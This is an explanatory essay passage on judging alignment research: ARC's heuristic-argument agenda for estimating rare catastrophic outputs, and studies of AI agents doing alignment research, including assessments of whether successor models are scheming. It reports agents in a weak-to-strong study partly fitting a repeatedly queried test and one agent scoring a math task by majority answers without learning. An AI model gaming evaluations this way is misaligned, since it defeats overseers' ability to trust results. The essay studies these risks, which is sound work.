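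### Heuristic arguments in 2026

The signs can be tested on a current research agenda at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). After its work on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC wanted a way to explain a neural network's behaviour that was more rigorous than a description in words but more achievable than a proof. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run. A heuristic argument instead estimates what a network will do from its structure, treating its parts as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

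ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that calls an AI system's output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one output in a million. If the system's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the system, while estimating the three conditions' chances separately would take about three million.

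In 2025 ARC made this its main goal. Its matching sampling principle is roughly that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network itself, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. People may not be able to understand the explanation. ARC expects an algorithm that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure to exploit.

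ARC's goal has the unusual advantage of including its own baseline, so from the first experiment its researchers can compare their methods with random sampling. Sparse autoencoders had no such baseline at first, and other groups made the informative comparisons later.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reported a clear win in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which studied simple, untrained networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts with the average and spread of the possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any input through the network. It also tracks higher-order quantities that measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve.

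The method provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width, for a given depth and a small enough target error. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer, a property ARC wants for estimating the probability of catastrophes.

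The main technical weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the width, and *K* is a number that users can raise to get more accuracy by doing more computation. With a width of 256 and *K* = 3, going from 4 layers to 64 multiplies this limit by 16³, or 4,096. The proofs also assume simplified activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's input into its output, although the experiments used a standard one.

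Anyone can check this result, since ARC published the proofs and the code. The broader principle is harder to challenge. In ARC's first version of it, the explanation could have contained the right answer, so ARC now requires the algorithm to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works out its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. ARC has no formal definition of this word but says that its researchers have strong enough opinions to guide their work. Whether a counterexample counts might therefore depend on those opinions.

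ARC's blog directs readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on obstacles the agenda faces.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and recorded his expectations. He divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

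These forecasts are useful, but failure would count little against his judgement, because he gives it a 90% chance. It is easier to hold him to his promise of an early answer. But he did not specify in his announcement which result would count as failure, and in 2018 he was too optimistic about his timetable for amplification. ARC could help people judge the agenda in 2027 by naming a kind of trained network and a date by which it expects to beat sampling on it.

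Other groups have made little use of the agenda so far. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that between one and ten people work on it full time, while over 500 work on the family of methods that includes RLHF. With so few people, low uptake is weak evidence against the agenda. The entry lists one paper by John Dunbar on a related ARC conjecture, which suggests that the questions interest people outside ARC.

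Opinion from other schools is mixed. Leopold Aschenbrenner was very sceptical in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and intuition rather than sophisticated theory. Companies don't yet use ARC's methods to align their models, so nothing since has refuted his view. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* found the questions productive but wanted far more empirical work. Wu and colleagues' experiments partly meet that request.

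Some replies to *Returning to ARC* disputed whether current alignment methods amount to much more than ordinary reinforcement learning, which affects how much the world needs a backup plan. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He himself says that one of the main arguments against ARC is that existing methods might work in principle and fail only because people apply them badly.

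The agenda seems to be producing further research. In a June 2026 post excerpted by the AI news aggregator PulseAugur, ARC's Mike Winer says the matching sampling principle has generated many concrete technical problems. This is a good answer to Arnold's question, but Winer works on the agenda.

Wentworth's argument is a reason for caution about this encouraging evidence. ARC began with the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, moved to explaining networks, then to estimating their average output, and has had its clearest success on random, untrained networks. Each step made progress easier to see. Bob's career might look the same from outside, but ARC has said how each smaller problem is supposed to lead back to the original one, and the next link can be tested. In 2025 it reported some progress on trained two-layer networks, which have structure that random networks lack.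 The sequence will look like a sensible way to approach a hard problem if ARC's methods keep beating sampling as trained networks get deeper, but the work on random networks will look much more like searching under the streetlight if the advantage disappears once networks have learned anything complicated.

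## Can alignment research done by AI systems be judged in time?

Christiano thinks AI will probably make ARC's researchers obsolete before they reach their most ambitious goals. AI systems already do some alignment research. In an Anthropic study published in August 2026, teams of AI agents devised, ran and wrote up 1,601 methods for training bad behaviour out of language models, far more than people could check by rerunning them. Citations and adoption by other groups come far too slowly to keep up with work produced at this speed.

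Alignment research done by AI systems may also need to be judged sooner than Prout's theory did, since chemists could be wrong about that for decades without serious consequences. A leading plan for making very capable AI safe is to have each generation of systems do much of the safety research on the next. If a company uses that research to decide whether to deploy a new system, a mistake in it matters immediately.

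### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, explain how this plan could fail even if the AI agents are not trying to sabotage it. All four work at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate. In their version, people first confirm that an initial agent is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. People and copies of this agent then study its successor and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next system.

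Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether it was done correctly. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though some are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to define a bus. The plan depends on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because people make systematic errors when judging the results. These include deciding what a collection of experiments implies about a new system's safety and which lines of research to pursue.

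Capability researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve. Alignment researchers can't safely give a system the chance to do serious harm, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, and experiments on weaker systems. Someone then has to judge how much these proxies reveal about whether the system would do serious harm if it could.

People make mistakes in these judgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. One reason is that developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, and reviewers would notice half of them. If training removes 90% of the noticeable errors and none of the rest, 55 remain, of which reviewers will catch only 5. The papers are better, but a clean review is much weaker evidence that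 they are right.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Agents can produce more papers than reviewers have time to read properly, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Because copies of one model share the same training, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Science has progressed despite many bad judgements, such as the long belief in the ether, because later work exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, the first clear sign that an assessment was wrong might be a deployed system doing serious damage.

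### Five studies that share one assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies may all depend on the same assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming. A safe system passes every study, and a scheming one passes any single study 20% of the time. If the system passes one study, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%.

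If it passes five independent studies, the probability that it is scheming falls further, to about 0.03%, because a scheming system would pass all five only 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of the time.

Now suppose that all five studies depend on one assumption, for example that scheming always leaves a certain trace in the network's activity, and that there is a 10% chance this assumption is false, in which case a scheming system passes all five. Each study is as strong as before if a scheming system independently passes it 11.1% of the time when the assumption is true, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 ≈ 0.2. The chance that the system passes all five is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵, which is almost exactly 10%.

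| Studies the system has passed | Chance that a scheming system passes them all | Probability that this system is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 17% |
| Five independent studies | 0.032% | 0.03% |
| Five that share the assumption | 10% | 9.1% |
| Those five and one that doesn't need the assumption | 2% | 2.0% |

An assessor who wrongly treated the five related studies as independent would estimate the risk at about 1 in 3,000 when it was 1 in 11. A hundred more studies that rely on the same assumption could not bring the risk below 9.1%, but a single study that doesn't rely on it brings the risk down to 2%.

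The assessor therefore has to know what the studies have in common. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, which is much harder to notice than two papers using the same interpretability technique. They also doubt that debate and similar methods can fix this in their current form, because those methods split a question into parts without a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

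### A more hopeful view

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more optimistic in his essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (April 2025). He focused on an early goal, getting AI systems to do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and asked how people would know whether the research was good.

His answer depends on how people evaluate different kinds of research. In what he calls "number go up" work, people can use a precise measure to check whether a method has improved. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they rely on experiments and on formal methods such as mathematical proof. They still have to interpret the results, but they have a good record of agreeing. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can only think and argue, and disagreements often last.

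Carlsmith puts the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling in the conceptual group. Each made claims about future systems that nobody could test when the paper came out.

He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science and that people should be able to judge it about as well as they judge biology. Companies that want AI to do biology will have to learn how to evaluate the results, and alignment researchers could use what those companies learn. Once AI systems can do empirical alignment research, people could use them to run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate research, and so get better at judging conceptual work.

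Carlsmith also describes several difficulties. People can usually assume that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but have less reason to assume this about an AI system. People also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so he asks who decides what counts as top-expert level. Marks and Ngo would probably give different answers. And the techniques that companies develop for other sciences might arrive too late.

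Bowkis and colleagues are less willing to assume that empirical alignment research can be judged reliably. An agent that looks for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the results, so work that seems crisp involves many fuzzy decisions. Biologists make such decisions too, as Carlsmith could reply, but they usually find out about a bad one when a later experiment fails. Alignment researchers can count on this only while the systems they study are too weak to do much harm.

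Both accounts could be right about different steps. People may be able to judge most individual experiments on current systems, as Carlsmith expects, and still misjudge what the experiments together imply about a more capable system. Carlsmith agrees that this inference is partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that people could manage it for the first human-level AI researchers without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues consider a longer chain of systems, in which people understand less of the research at each step.

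### Research with a score

The most successful experiments so far have used problems with a clear measure of success. One such problem is weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The question is whether the stronger model copies the weak one's mistakes or uses what it already knows to do better.

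They measured this by the performance gap recovered, which compares three scores:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained by the weak one} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 80% of the time when trained on correct labels. If the strong model is right 75% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one.

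When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% with a training method that reinforced its own confident answers. Burns and colleagues warned that these results may overstate how well the methods would work on future systems. The human-written text that current models learned from already included human-level answers to many of these tasks, but a future system might have no examples of superhuman answers to learn from.

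In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results on a forum. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had scored 0.23 after seven days of adjusting four existing methods. The copies reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

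The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly learning which answers scored well on the test. Wen and colleagues accept that the test had in effect become practice material, and they tried two of the agents' methods on new subjects. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

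Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. They suspect that their setup was not good enough to bring out what the model knew.

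In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and used this to score well without learning anything from the weak model. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry, but none of them had predicted such tricks. Anthropic concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took more precautions. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to test for, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 competed and cooperated for up to 48 hours to improve a small, openly available model. The agents wrote a short paper on each method before they saw its results, and a separate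 AI system checked that the code did what the paper described.

The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect result each method covered on three to five benchmarks, and took the geometric mean as its score. If a method covers 40% of the distance on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, its score is the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 20%, whereas the ordinary average would be 28%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

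For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then tested one leading method for each behaviour with Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. They had not used Petri to choose the methods, and the improved models did better in almost every case. These results are much stronger evidence than high scores on the tests the agents had practised on.

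The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' best method was chosen from about 150. If all the methods were equally good and the scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per behaviour, would average only about 1. Chen and colleagues make the same point and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

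In one study, agents working on the same problem tended to settle on the same kind of solution. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on better answers it had written itself, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking trained it on preferences between answers. This does little harm if researchers use a benchmark to choose the best method, since one good method is enough. But if someone cited fifty papers on such similar methods as evidence that a system was safe, the fifty might provide little more evidence than one.

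A final experiment came closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Because the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that they did not test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks.

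### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no benchmark could settle. They recruited researchers who had written two papers for NeurIPS that were not yet public. These researchers gave the papers' main questions to AI agents and graded the agents' work, a method the study calls shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

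Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. They had six days and $3,000 for each question, as well as computing power for experiments. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the first paper scored 2 and the second scored 1.

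The graders were impressed by the agents' engineering and literature reviews, and thought their first ideas were sensible. The agents' main failures were in judgement. The agent working on the second question tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

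AI reviewers had already made nearly the same criticism. The agents could ask for reviews of their drafts, and their own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But the system listed serious objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications instead of starting again. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

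The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question their own way, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They published the reviews so that others could check them. Before the experiment, they asked twelve collaborators to estimate the chance that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance, and the median estimate was 30%. A second attempt at one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

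This method gives a more informed verdict than conference review, and it prevents a developer from submitting many papers and announcing only the one that was accepted. But it takes an expert days to grade each paper, which is why the study covered only two. If careful grading took two days per method, one person would need about thirteen working years to grade the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August study.

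The two rejected papers were also easy cases, because anyone with the right knowledge could see that they were poor. Bowkis and colleagues worry about wrong papers that convince experts, and agents that write better papers will produce more of those. They suggest testing reviewers on problems with known answers. For example, researchers could plant errors in papers and count how many the reviewers find, or see whether non-experts with AI help reach the same verdict as an expert.

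Before anyone relied on a safety assessment, tests like these would show how often its reviewers miss things. But the tests need an expert who can supply the right answer, so a good result would be weaker evidence that reviewers can judge research no expert understands.
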